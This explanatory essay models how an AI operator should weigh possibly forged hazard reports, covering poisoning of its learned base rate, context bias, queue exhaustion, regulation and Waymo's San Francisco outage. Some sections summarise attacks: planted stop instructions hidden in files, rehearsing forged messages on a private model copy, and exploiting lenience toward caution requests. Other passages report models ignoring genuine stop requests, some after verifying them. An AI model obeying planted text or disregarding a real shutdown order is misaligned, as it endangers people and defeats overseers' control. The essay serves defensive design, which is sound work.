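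The operator's resources are also limited, and a forger can try to exhaust them first. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) describes attacks on a simulated centre whose staff inspect cybersecurity alerts. A program had learned when to call in extra staff, on the assumption that an attacker would add false alerts in batches of 60. When the attacker was allowed to use batches of 30, a few false alerts made the program call in a disproportionate number of extra staff. Once no extra staff were left, the attacker used its remaining alerts to build up a large backlog. Retraining the program against this attacker fixed the weakness, and a further search found no new harmful attack.

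The bridge game could mislead its designers in a similar way. It lets forgers choose only how many reports to send. A real forger also chooses when to send them, and ten in the busiest hour of the day may do more damage than a hundred spread over a month.

### Forgers who fear exposure

In the simplest version of the game, a forger pays k whether or not the trains stop. But an operator usually learns that a report was false only by halting and sending somebody to look. Suppose that each halt caused by a forgery costs the forger an extra amount x on average, through prosecution, dismissal or loss of trust. Forging then pays when s × g > k + s × x, so the operator can act on a share of reports up to

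s = k / (g − x)

If x is £5,000, the operator can halt for 1% of reports without attracting forgeries. At £9,000 the share is 5%, and at £9,950 or more the operator can halt for every report. A 1% chance of losing £1 million would be enough to allow this. Most of the increase in the share comes as x approaches £9,950, so a penalty that cancels half of the forger's gain achieves very little.

Brown's interviews suggest that the fear of losing trust can restrain even violent groups. The Basque separatist group ETA gave misleading warnings to lure police into ambushes, but it avoided pure hoaxes. Antton Etxebeste said that hoaxes "would have discredited us", and Spanish counterterrorism officers confirmed that ETA hadn't used them. The group needed the police to believe its real warnings because civilian deaths did it serious political harm.

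The Irish Republican Army (IRA) was less careful of its credibility. Its members called a hoax "the 10p", after the price of a call from a phone box. In December 1991 the IRA threatened London's main railway stations and set off one small bomb near one of them. The authorities shut down the whole commuter network, which stranded 450,000 passengers and cost about £50 million. Brown attributes the difference between the groups to how much each valued being believed later. An anonymous account created this morning has no credibility to lose, so x is close to zero for a forger who uses one.

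Brown also found that frequent pranks by outsiders can make militants more truthful. If pranksters are already disrupting the city, a militant group gains little from its own hoaxes, which still damage its reputation. This may reduce hoaxes from groups that care about being believed, but the operator still has to deal with the pranks.

### Fakes that the operator can detect

The assumption that forged reports look exactly like honest ones is the one that does the most damage. Suppose the operator has evidence of sensitivity d′, as in the signal detection model, and that forged reports score no better than honest mistakes. Forgers now care only about how often the operator halts for a false report, and the operator can keep that share at 0.5% while acting on many more of the true ones:

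| Sensitivity, d′ | True reports acted on | Gain a year without commitment | Gain a year with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | £0 | £0.025 million |
| 1 | 6% | £0.18 million | £0.55 million |
| 2 | 28% | £1.65 million | £2.79 million |
| 3 | 66% | £5.38 million | £6.61 million |

With a d′ of 2, the operator gains £1.65 million a year even without commitment. Forgers would have to send nearly 23,000 reports a year, or more than 60 a day, to keep the gain that low. Few could send that many, so the true gain would probably be higher.

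These figures fall sharply if forgers learn to copy true reports. If forgeries score as well as genuine warnings, the operator will act on both equally often, so to deter forgery it can again act on only 0.5% of true reports. With a d′ of 2 and a commitment, its gain drops from £2.79 million to about £50,000. The source of the evidence therefore matters more than the quantity. A forger can easily add a photograph, a precise location and some engineering vocabulary to a message, but would find it much harder to change the reading on a strain gauge that the railway owns.

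The operator might instead use a detector that looks for signs of forgery, such as traces of AI editing in a picture. Suppose it flags 90% of forged reports and 5% of honest ones, and the operator ignores whatever it flags. Only one forgery in ten gets past it, so the operator can halt for 5% of the unflagged reports without making forgery profitable, and gains about £240,000 a year. If the detector caught 99% of forgeries, the gain would be about £2.4 million, and at 99.5% the operator could halt for every unflagged report. A 90% detector therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved, because forging a report costs so little compared with what a halt is worth to the forger.

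In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) analysed a cheap-talk game with an imperfect lie detector. The game is harsher than the bridge case because the sender always wants to mislead. Their numerical results suggest that a better detector never hurts the receiver, but helps only when the receiver is fairly unsure at the start. If one possibility is already likely enough, the receiver should ignore both the message and the detector. They also found that detectors that catch more lies but make more false accusations encourage more honest messages than cautious detectors do.

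The hour after an earthquake is a good example of when to ignore a forgery detector. Suppose the operator thinks a picture of a broken bridge has a 10% chance of being genuine and is otherwise a forgery, and the detector flags it. Flags are 18 times as common for forgeries as for honest reports, so the probability of damage falls to about 0.6%. That is still six times the halt threshold, so the trains should stop.

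### Is it defensible to halt at random?

An operator that decides at random which warnings to act on could stop the trains for one track worker and ignore an equally accurate warning from another. If an accident followed the ignored warning, no inquiry would accept a random number as the explanation. British signallers who ignored 199 out of every 200 reports of a struck bridge would also be breaking their rules.

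Hardly anyone minds that ticket inspectors choose people at random. This comparison supports random checks on senders much better than random halts, because people may die if the operator skips a warning, while a passenger loses nothing by being skipped.

Police in Northern Ireland didn't ignore bomb warnings at random, even though Belfast had about twenty hoaxes a day in 1971. Former officers told Brown that they felt bound to look into every warning, and one said, "we had no choice but to go". They gave only a cursory check to a call that sounded childish. Their practice seems consistent with the game, which recommends ignoring most reports only once forgeries are common enough. A journalist whose newsroom took many of the calls recalled about as many genuine warnings as hoaxes. With roughly half of the warnings true, the police were far from the point where ignoring one made sense. The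 imaginary bridge has a base rate of 1 in 500, so it would take far fewer hoaxes to reach that point.

The game doesn't strictly require a random number either. Forgers must be unable to predict which reports will succeed, and an operator can ensure this by halting for the reports with the best evidence of a kind forgers can't copy. With a d′ of 2, that rule acts on 28% of true warnings, compared with 0.5% for a random choice, and it attracts no more forgeries. The operator can also tell the inquiry what the ignored report lacked.

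Without such evidence, the objection to random halting seems right, and the railway would do better to pay for a way to check reports. A guard at the bridge day and night who could check every report before a train arrived might cost £300,000 a year and would save the railway about £9.7 million.

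## Can false reports wear down an AI operator?

A saboteur could send false hazard reports until the AI operator stops responding to real ones. Human staff may respond more slowly after many false alarms, partly because they have too much to do. An AI operator doesn't tire, but its response can weaken for other reasons. It may learn that reports are usually false, or its training may penalise needless halts. Earlier false alarms may still be in its context when it judges the next report. Its supervisors may also make it less sensitive to reports.

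### Learning a lower base rate

Suppose the operator has five years of records for the imaginary bridge, containing 2,500 reports, of which 5 were true. A standard Bayesian method describes its belief about the base rate with a beta distribution, whose two parameters here are 5 (true reports) and 2,495 (false ones). Each newly checked report adds 1 to one of the parameters, and the estimated base rate is the first parameter divided by their sum. After F forged reports, all of which engineers inspect and correctly record as false, the estimate is

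5 / (2,500 + F)

| Forged reports, F | Estimated base rate | Compared with p* = 0.0010 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | Twice as high |
| 500 | 0.0017 | Higher |
| 1,500 | 0.0013 | Higher |
| 2,500 | 0.0010 | Equal |
| 5,000 | 0.0007 | Lower |

The forger needs just over 2,500 forgeries, costing about £125,000, to push the estimate below the halt threshold. If the operator used only one year of records, just over 500 would be enough. Longer records make the attack more expensive, but they also make the operator slower to notice a real change, such as a bridge that has begun to decay.

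While the forgeries keep arriving, the lower estimate is accurate, and halting for reports that all look alike costs more than it saves. The estimate becomes wrong when the forger stops. One report in 500 is then true again, but the operator doesn't find out because it no longer halts or sends anyone to look. It gives up £5.0 million a year for as long as this lasts. If engineers inspected every report for one more year and found the one true report expected, the estimate would rise to 6 / 5,501, or about 0.0011, and the operator would start halting again. Some inspections therefore need to continue even after the operator has stopped halting.

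Cleaning the data wouldn't help, because every forged report really was false, so the records contain no errors to correct. Keeping separate counts for different senders helps somewhat, since it protects warnings from staff, but it makes warnings from the public easier to silence. Suppose track workers sent 250 of the 2,500 reports, including 2 of the 5 true ones. Forgeries sent through a public web form would leave the track workers' rate at 1 in 125. But the public's record would be only 3 true reports in 2,250, and about 750 forgeries would push it below p*.

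Security researchers have long studied attacks on systems that learn from what they observe. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and treat departures from it as attacks. An attacker who can influence the training data can train such a detector to miss a later attack. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning on detectors for industrial control systems that keep retraining on new sensor readings. The number of poisoned samples needed grew in proportion to the size of the false signal the attacker wanted to hide, so a patient attacker could hide a larger one.

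*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) proposes running two detectors, one using shorter stretches of data and the other using longer ones, with either able to raise the alarm. The attacker then has to fool both at once. A bridge operator could similarly keep one base-rate estimate from the past year and another from all its records, and halt if either was above p*. This would cause more needless halts after a real fall in the base rate.

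Software that chooses between tools has the same weakness. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that recommends software libraries based on their recorded success rates. An attacker submits false failures for a safe library and false successes for a malicious one. The paper suggests checking whether a single source supplies a disproportionate share of the results, such as 90% of a tool's failures. An attacker could probably evade this check by spreading the reports across hundreds of accounts.

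### Training that penalises halts

Designers may also train an operator on feedback about its past decisions. With a sensitivity of 2 and the best criterion, the bridge operator makes about 1,400 needless halts for each real hazard it misses. If the training treated a miss as only 100 times as bad as a needless halt, instead of about 1,000 times, the operator's halt threshold would end up at about 1%. Needless halts would fall from 128 a year to 18, which would look like a great improvement, but the operator would catch only 58% of real hazards instead of 91%.

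Some designers deliberately penalise caution. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security operations centres, where staff sort through alerts about possible cyberattacks. The agent is trained with a small penalty for each investigative step, and it archives alerts that don't pass a strict confidence test. According to the paper, such centres lose money through "wasted human attention", not missed attacks. As a safeguard, the agent must pass a case to a human when it is very uncertain, but this wouldn't catch an alert it had confidently and wrongly dismissed.

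Tired supervisors can unintentionally push training in the same direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an inattentive overseer may approve a system's plans too quickly, and that training on those approvals can reward the system for reducing friction. Halting causes more friction than almost anything else an AI operator can do, so an operator trained on busy staff's approvals could learn to avoid it.

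### Earlier verdicts in the context

A language model judges each report together with the other text in its context, which may include earlier reports and its own verdicts on them. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of similar verdicts affects the next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready to use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. The models saw each question either on its own or after 5 to 50 earlier ones. In the skewed runs, 90% of the earlier answers were the same.

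Earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as strong on items where a model was already unsure, and a run of "no" answers had about one and a half times the effect of a run of "yes" answers. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. If hazard reports work the same way, a forger would need only a handful of recent false reports to get the full effect, and sending hundreds more would not increase it.

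The size of the shift is uncertain, partly because about 7% of the responses were unreadable. Under the least favourable assumption about those responses, the shift almost disappears. None of the questions was about an alarm. No study appears to have tested alarm fatigue in AI agents directly, by giving an agent a long series of false hazard reports followed by a real one.

Two other studies support the general worry. *Judged in Company* (2026) asked models to judge items in batches, then shuffled the items into new batches. This changed 11% to 22% of the five main models' verdicts on harmfulness and grading. Rewording the instructions or renaming labels alone changed at most 8.4%. A forger might therefore affect the verdict on a real report by sending false ones to be judged alongside it.

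*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that decide which items in a queue to release. After correctly releasing one item, many of them wrongly released a restricted item that resembled it. An operator that had rightly dismissed a fake picture of a broken bridge might then dismiss a genuine one. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Temkit's simplest remedy is to judge every item in a fresh context. This should work for hazard reports too, although the operator would still need a record of earlier reports to notice that thirty came from one account.

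### Supervisors who turn it down

A forger can also wear down the people in charge. Every halt caused by a forged report brings complaints, which managers can end by raising the threshold for halting or switching the system off. They may do this even without a forger. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, people will be tempted to mute the alerts.

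When the operator is software, its owners can at least require a written reason for every change to the threshold, including the value of an averted disaster that the new setting implies.

### Stop requests that models could not verify

The closest experiments on stopping gave models orders to stop work, not reports of danger. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded computing tasks and recorded how seven models responded. In one set of runs, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. In another, the researchers hid a stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, where obeying it counted as a mistake. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

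| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Models that stopped readily for genuine requests also tended to stop for planted ones. In signal detection theory, much of the difference between models is in the criterion, which is how much evidence a model needs before it stops. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Fable 5 both have a d′, a measure of how well they distinguish genuine requests from planted ones, of roughly 2.5, but Fable 5 needed much stronger evidence to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a d′ of only about 0.9. These estimates are rough because there were few planted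 requests, and all of them used wording that models rarely disobeyed in genuine requests.

Giving the models a tool for checking the sender's signature helped most of them stop when they should. Fable 5's rate of failing to stop on these tasks fell from 23.0% to zero, and Qwen's fell from 47.5% to 11.7%. Qwen often called a request suspicious without using the tool to check it. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, sometimes because they had nearly finished. Pausing a coding task does little harm, so the same models might behave differently if a halt stranded a train.

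Models also respond to unverified claims according to who makes them. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested models in Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. When a model trusted the accuser, a false accusation changed its beliefs about as much as a true one. Larger models were better at resisting accusers they distrusted. An AI operator that receives two conflicting warnings might therefore follow the sender it trusts more, which makes a stolen staff login useful to someone forging reports.

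A chatbot usually does very little harm by believing a report of an emergency that may be false. *MortalMATH* (2026) tests models with users who ask for help with a maths problem while describing situations that range from a noisy airport to a stroke. In the gravest cases, it counts a correct maths answer as a bad sign, since the model should have dealt with the emergency. That makes sense when the response is to tell somebody to call an ambulance, but a grid operator can't treat every message from a frightened person as a real emergency.

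### When a search finds nothing

Security alerts offer better evidence on how agents investigate doubtful warnings. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,247 alerts from a replayed four-day cyberattack to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Of these, 225 came from the attack and the rest were harmless. The model could search the network's logs before it dismissed an alert or passed it to a human. It dismissed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organising its reasoning it used.

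Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. With a method called ReAct, in which each search guides the next step, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned some. It seems to have treated the lack of records as evidence of safety. An AI operator could make the same mistake if it looked for other reports of a broken rural bridge at 3 a.m., found none, and kept the trains running. Few people are near such a bridge at that hour, so the lack of other reports is only weak evidence that it is intact.

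Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions worse. One self-checking method corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones. Tsegai and colleagues did much better with a system in which separate agents investigate, challenge the conclusion and judge the result. The system also requires stronger evidence than usual to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to humans.

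About 18% of the alerts in this test were real, which is unrealistically high. The new system wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If it performed equally well where 0.01% of alerts were real, only about one in 120 of the alerts it passed on would be real, and its supervisors might start to mute it.

Other models make the opposite mistake. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), a model received official US weather-alert data and had to rate the danger. It reported some level of danger in 87.5% of the 32 cases with no alert in force, though many of the false alarms were mild. Adding one sentence about how to treat the absence of an alert reduced this to 31.3%, and the full set of instructions reduced it to zero. The instructions for an AI operator should therefore state what a lack of evidence means for each source. For example, they could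 say that an empty feed from a working bridge camera is a fault and that a quiet public phone line is normal.

### Identical copies

Human controllers differ in experience and temperament, so a forged message that fools one may not fool another. Copies of the same AI operator with the same instructions have the same threshold for halting, so a message that works at one bridge will probably work at all of them. If the operator uses a public model, a forger can test messages on a private copy. If one in twenty forged messages would cause a halt, a forger who tried 60 independent versions would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked, and could then send it to a hundred bridges.

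Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models and suppliers can create the same weakness in otherwise unrelated organisations. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) adds that similar agents can overload a shared resource by acting alike, and recommends auditing for simultaneous failures. If a hundred bridges closed at once, the railway would soon run out of inspectors. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that four models in a simulated nuclear control room mostly failed in different attack sessions, so using different models at different sites might limit the damage. Rehearsal is also less reliable for a forger who can't copy the private instructions and sensor data.

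Software also has advantages over staff. Its owners can fix the threshold for halting and prevent the operator from changing it, however many false reports arrive. They can log the information it had at each decision, and regularly replay old reports of real damage to check whether it still halts. If an operator should halt for 91% of these, a fall to 80% would show up fairly clearly in 100 replays. Real records probably make better tests than invented ones, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Biyani and colleagues found that tests built from real conversations with developers were harder to recognise than those built from standard benchmarks.

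Designers can also require a system to complete set steps before it takes drastic action. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a cyber-defence system that must gather certain evidence before it intervenes. Its false-positive rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier systems, and it caught 96% of attacks. A railway, however, would have to stop or slow the trains first and gather the evidence afterwards.

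### What developers and regulators ask

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude AI models to behave. It says that Claude often can't verify what it hears, that it may be the target of "deliberate deception designed to trigger harmful interventions", and that errors can repeat across many conversations. For these reasons, it asks Claude to keep a strong preference for conventional behaviour. If Claude thinks it should depart from what its users want, it should choose "the most cautious action available", such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

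The constitution also lets Claude be less wary of unverified instructions to be more cautious, much as railways require less proof to stop a train than to release it. This is harmless in most conversations, but a forger could exploit it to cause needless halts, because a request to stop the trains sounds like a request for caution.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The people who oversee such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act also requires automatic logs, protection against data poisoning, and measures against harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for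 AI in regulated products. Railways are not on the list, and the Act leaves most requirements for AI in rail equipment to separate rail law.

The stop button stops only the AI system, not the infrastructure it runs. Switching off an AI that balances a power grid leaves the grid running, so a person or another system has to take over within seconds. A grid company could therefore have a working stop button but no safe state to reach by pressing it.

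In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. They advise infrastructure owners to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings. Under that advice, a language model could pass on a hazard report or summarise the evidence, but other controls or a person should decide whether to halt.

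Thapa and colleagues argue that existing frameworks offer useful principles but limited guidance on running old equipment continuously, using vendor-controlled models, and making decisions in time. None of the three documents gives a probability above which an AI operator should halt.

### Is "cautious" well defined when halting does harm?

On a railway, "cautious" nearly always means stopping or slowing down. Elsewhere, people could reasonably disagree about whether the cautious action is the one that departs least from normal operation, the one that is easiest to undo, or the one with the lowest expected harm. Even at the bridge, departing least from normal operation would mean keeping the trains running, unless the rulebook already treats stopping as the normal response to a report of damage.

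Anthropic's document addresses part of the problem by comparing Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand instead of stopping partway through, because an unfinished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. This is good advice for a task with a beginning and an end, but an AI operator that runs a power grid is always partway through, so it has no earlier moment at which to decline.

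Suppose someone reports that a live power line has fallen beside a footpath. Cutting the power would black out a district, with a 1% chance that somebody dies as a result. If the report is true, leaving the line live has a 20% chance of killing somebody. Counting only deaths, the operator should cut the power if the report is more than 5% likely to be true. That threshold is fifty times the bridge's, so a message that would easily justify stopping a train may be too weak to justify a blackout. The operator can't work out the threshold from an instruction to be cautious, because it needs estimates of both risks.

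The legal scholar Yuval Shany describes Claude's constitution as mostly setting broad standards instead of clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Broad standards help in situations nobody foresaw. But models may apply them unevenly, as *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) found when it tested models that check a coding agent's actions for danger. With only general definitions of what to stop, the eight leading models caught 85% to 90% of hazards but also interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Adding examples of what to stop and what to allow improved detection and reduced interruptions for nearly all the models tested. The firm behind the research is developing such a product, so it has an interest in the result.

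Each check covered 23 rules. If each rule wrongly stopped 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, together they would stop about 21%. A grid company that wrote a separate precautionary rule for every hazard it could think of might end up with an operator that kept cutting the power, even though each rule looked sensible on its own.

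## What can an operator do short of a full halt?

So far, the operator of the imaginary bridge could only halt or carry on. Real operators also have graded responses between the two. They can slow traffic so that it can stop within the distance visible ahead, halt at one site or everywhere, or hold traffic for a few minutes while somebody checks.

### When slowing down is best

Suppose that slowing the trains costs £1,000 in delays and would prevent half of the £10 million loss, because the driver of a slow train could see a gap in the track in time but not a cracked girder. If the probability of a real hazard is p, the expected costs are:

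- Carrying on: £10,000,000 × p
- Slowing down: £1,000 + £5,000,000 × p
- Halting: £10,000

Slowing is the cheapest of the three options when p is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 556. Carrying on is cheapest below that range, and halting is cheapest above it.

| Probability of a hazard | Carry on | Slow down | Halt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £1,000 | £1,500 | £10,000 | Carry on |
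| 1 in 2,000 | £5,000 | £3,500 | £10,000 | Slow down |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £6,000 | £10,000 | Slow down |
| 1 in 500 | £20,000 | £11,000 | £10,000 | Halt |

Slowing trains helps most when the chance of a real hazard is 1 in 1,000, the old halt threshold, where halting and carrying on cost the same. With honest reports and a sensitivity (d′) of 2, adding the option to slow raises the operator's yearly gain from £7.8 million to £8.1 million. Needless halts fall from 128 to 86 a year, but the operator also slows trains needlessly about 194 times a year.

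A graded response is worth using only if the fraction of the loss it prevents is larger than its cost as a fraction of a halt's cost. Here slowing costs a tenth as much as a halt and prevents half the loss. If it prevented only 5%, it would never be the best choice, however likely the hazard was. That may be why British rules don't let signallers use a slow train to test a bridge that might collapse under it.

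Slowing also makes the operator harder to exploit. With 500 forged reports a year, an operator that can only halt or carry on gains nothing from the reporting line, while one that slows for every report gains £4.0 million. Forgers would have to send about 4,500 reports a year to make carrying on the best choice.

But a saboteur can now prevent full halts more easily. Sending 56 forged reports a year, costing £2,800, would push the share of true reports below 1 in 556. The operator would then respond to a genuine warning by slowing the trains, which prevents only half the loss.

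### Halting at one site or everywhere

A vague warning justifies less drastic action than a precise one. Suppose someone reports that one of a line's 20 bridges is broken but doesn't say which. Halting at all 20 costs £200,000, which is cheaper than carrying on only if the report has more than a 2% chance of being true. At 1%, the total expected cost is £200,000 for halting at every bridge, £100,000 for carrying on and £70,000 for slowing at every bridge.

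Halting every site makes more sense when they could share a fault, such as an error in the software that runs them all. Under rules adopted in April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, can limit a fleet's size, location, speed or operating weather to suit the problem, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

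In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. That was a sensible precaution if the cars there could make the same mistake, and it still let them drive on city streets.

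### When a check is worth its price

Checking a report is valuable only if the result might change what the operator does. A check is worth at most the expected cost of acting without it, minus the expected cost of acting on a perfect and immediate answer. With such an answer, the operator would halt only for real hazards, at an expected cost of £10,000 × p.

| Probability of a hazard | Best choice without a check | Expected cost | Most a check is worth |
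|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Halt | £10,000 | £9,900 |
| 1 in 500 | Halt | £10,000 | £9,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Slow down | £6,000 | £5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Carry on | £1,000 | £999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Carry on | £100 | £100 |

Holding trains for a five-minute camera check costs about £320, including the delay. The check is well worth that if the report has a 1 in 500 chance of being true, and still worth it at 1 in 10,000, but not at 1 in 100,000.

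An imperfect check can be useless for deciding whether to halt, even when the operator is very unsure whether the hazard is real. Suppose a report has a 1 in 50 chance of being true, and the most reassuring phone call with the sender would cut its odds by a factor of ten. The probability would still be about 1 in 490, which is high enough to justify a halt. The call might help the inspectors find the damage, but the operator shouldn't delay the halt to make it.

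### Waiting for more evidence

Evidence often arrives a little at a time, so the operator also has to decide when it has enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for this during the Second World War, known as the sequential probability ratio test. The operator keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. It halts if the total reaches an upper boundary, dismisses the report if the total reaches a lower one, and otherwise waits for more evidence. The boundaries are approximately

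upper = (1 − m) / a

lower = m / (1 − a)

where a is the share of false reports for which the operator is willing to halt, and m is the share of real hazards it is willing to dismiss. If a is 5% and m is 1%, the upper boundary is 19.8 and the lower one is about 1/95.

Suppose a strain gauge on the bridge gives one reading a minute. Readings look abnormal 75% of the time if the bridge is damaged and 25% of the time if it is sound. Each abnormal reading therefore triples the likelihood ratio, and each normal one divides it by three. The operator halts once abnormal readings outnumber normal ones by three, and dismisses the report once normal readings outnumber abnormal ones by five.

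This takes about nine readings on average if the bridge is sound and six if it is damaged. The operator wrongly halts for 3.7% of false reports and dismisses 0.4% of real hazards. A test with a fixed number of readings would need about 17 to match those error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

If the operator holds trains during the readings, the delays cost about £0.3 million a year for 500 honest reports. The operator makes about 18 needless full halts and gains £9.5 million, compared with £5.0 million if it halts on every report. These figures assume that each reading is new evidence. If a gauge were stuck on "normal", the operator would dismiss a real hazard in five minutes.

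### If the hazard could strike during the wait

Wald's test applies the same penalty for taking another reading whether or not the hazard is real. That is reasonable while the trains are stopped, but if they keep running, waiting another minute is much more dangerous when the bridge is broken than when it is sound.

Suppose a damaged bridge has a 1% chance of failing under a train in each minute that trains keep running. If p is the probability that the report of damage is true, running trains for a minute has an expected cost of £100,000 × p, while holding them for a minute costs about £64 in delays. Holding them costs less when p is above about 1 in 1,560. A report with a 1 in 500 chance of being true is well above that threshold, so the trains should wait. If the first two gauge readings are normal, the probability falls to about 1 in 4,500, and the operator can let trains run while it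 collects the remaining readings.

This threshold is lower for hazards that could strike sooner. If the chance of failure is 20% per minute, the operator should hold trains for any hazard with a probability above about 1 in 31,000.

Some systems can't pause safely, so they keep running while the operator waits for evidence. The operator then has to accept weaker evidence for halting than it would if waiting were safe, because an accident could happen before stronger evidence arrives.

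### How checking capacity runs out

Holding trains until a crew checks the bridge works only if a crew is available. Suppose one crew covers a district's bridges around the clock and each check takes 90 minutes on average, including travel. The crew can do 16 checks a day, but reports will queue well before they reach 16 a day, because several may arrive together.

In the simplest queue model, reports arrive at random, the length of each check varies randomly, and the crew takes reports in order. If λ reports arrive each day and the crew can check μ a day, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check is 1 / (μ − λ) days.

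| Reports a day | Average time to clear a report |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours |
| 8 | 3 hours |
| 12 | 6 hours |
| 14 | 12 hours |
| 15 | 24 hours |
| 16 or more | No limit: the backlog keeps growing |

A forger could exploit this for as little as £350 a day. If a district has eight honest reports a day, seven forged ones at £50 each would raise the average wait for a crew from 3 hours to 24. If every reported bridge stays closed until the crew arrives, the average halt becomes eight times as long, including for honest reports.

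The model somewhat overstates the delay if checks always take the same time. If every check took exactly 90 minutes, the average delay at 15 reports a day, including the check itself, would be about 13 hours. The model also assumes that reports arrive independently, so it understates the delay when a storm or a forger produces dozens in an hour.

A second crew helps a lot when reports arrive almost as fast as one crew can inspect them. At 15 reports a day, adding a crew to the same queue would cut the average time to clear a report from 24 hours to about 1.9. The operator can also combine reports, because one inspection can settle a hundred messages about the same bridge, so a forger who wants to keep the crews busy has to name many different places.

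The crew also doesn't have to check reports in the order they arrive. It could start with the checks that prevent the most expected harm or delay per hour of work, so that a doubtful report about a quiet branch line doesn't keep a main line closed. The operator would need to limit how long low-priority reports can wait, or the crew would never check some of them.

### Waymo's backlog in San Francisco

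During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's staff could not keep up with requests from its cars to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says it detected the first dark signals around noon and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers.

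Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted its chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo notes that ordinary traffic or other drivers, not dark signals, caused some of the stops.

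*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, says the power cut reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles. Waymo counted 829, so the higher figure is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

At least three of the stopped cars still got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The staff shortage therefore also delayed dispatchers trying to report its effects.

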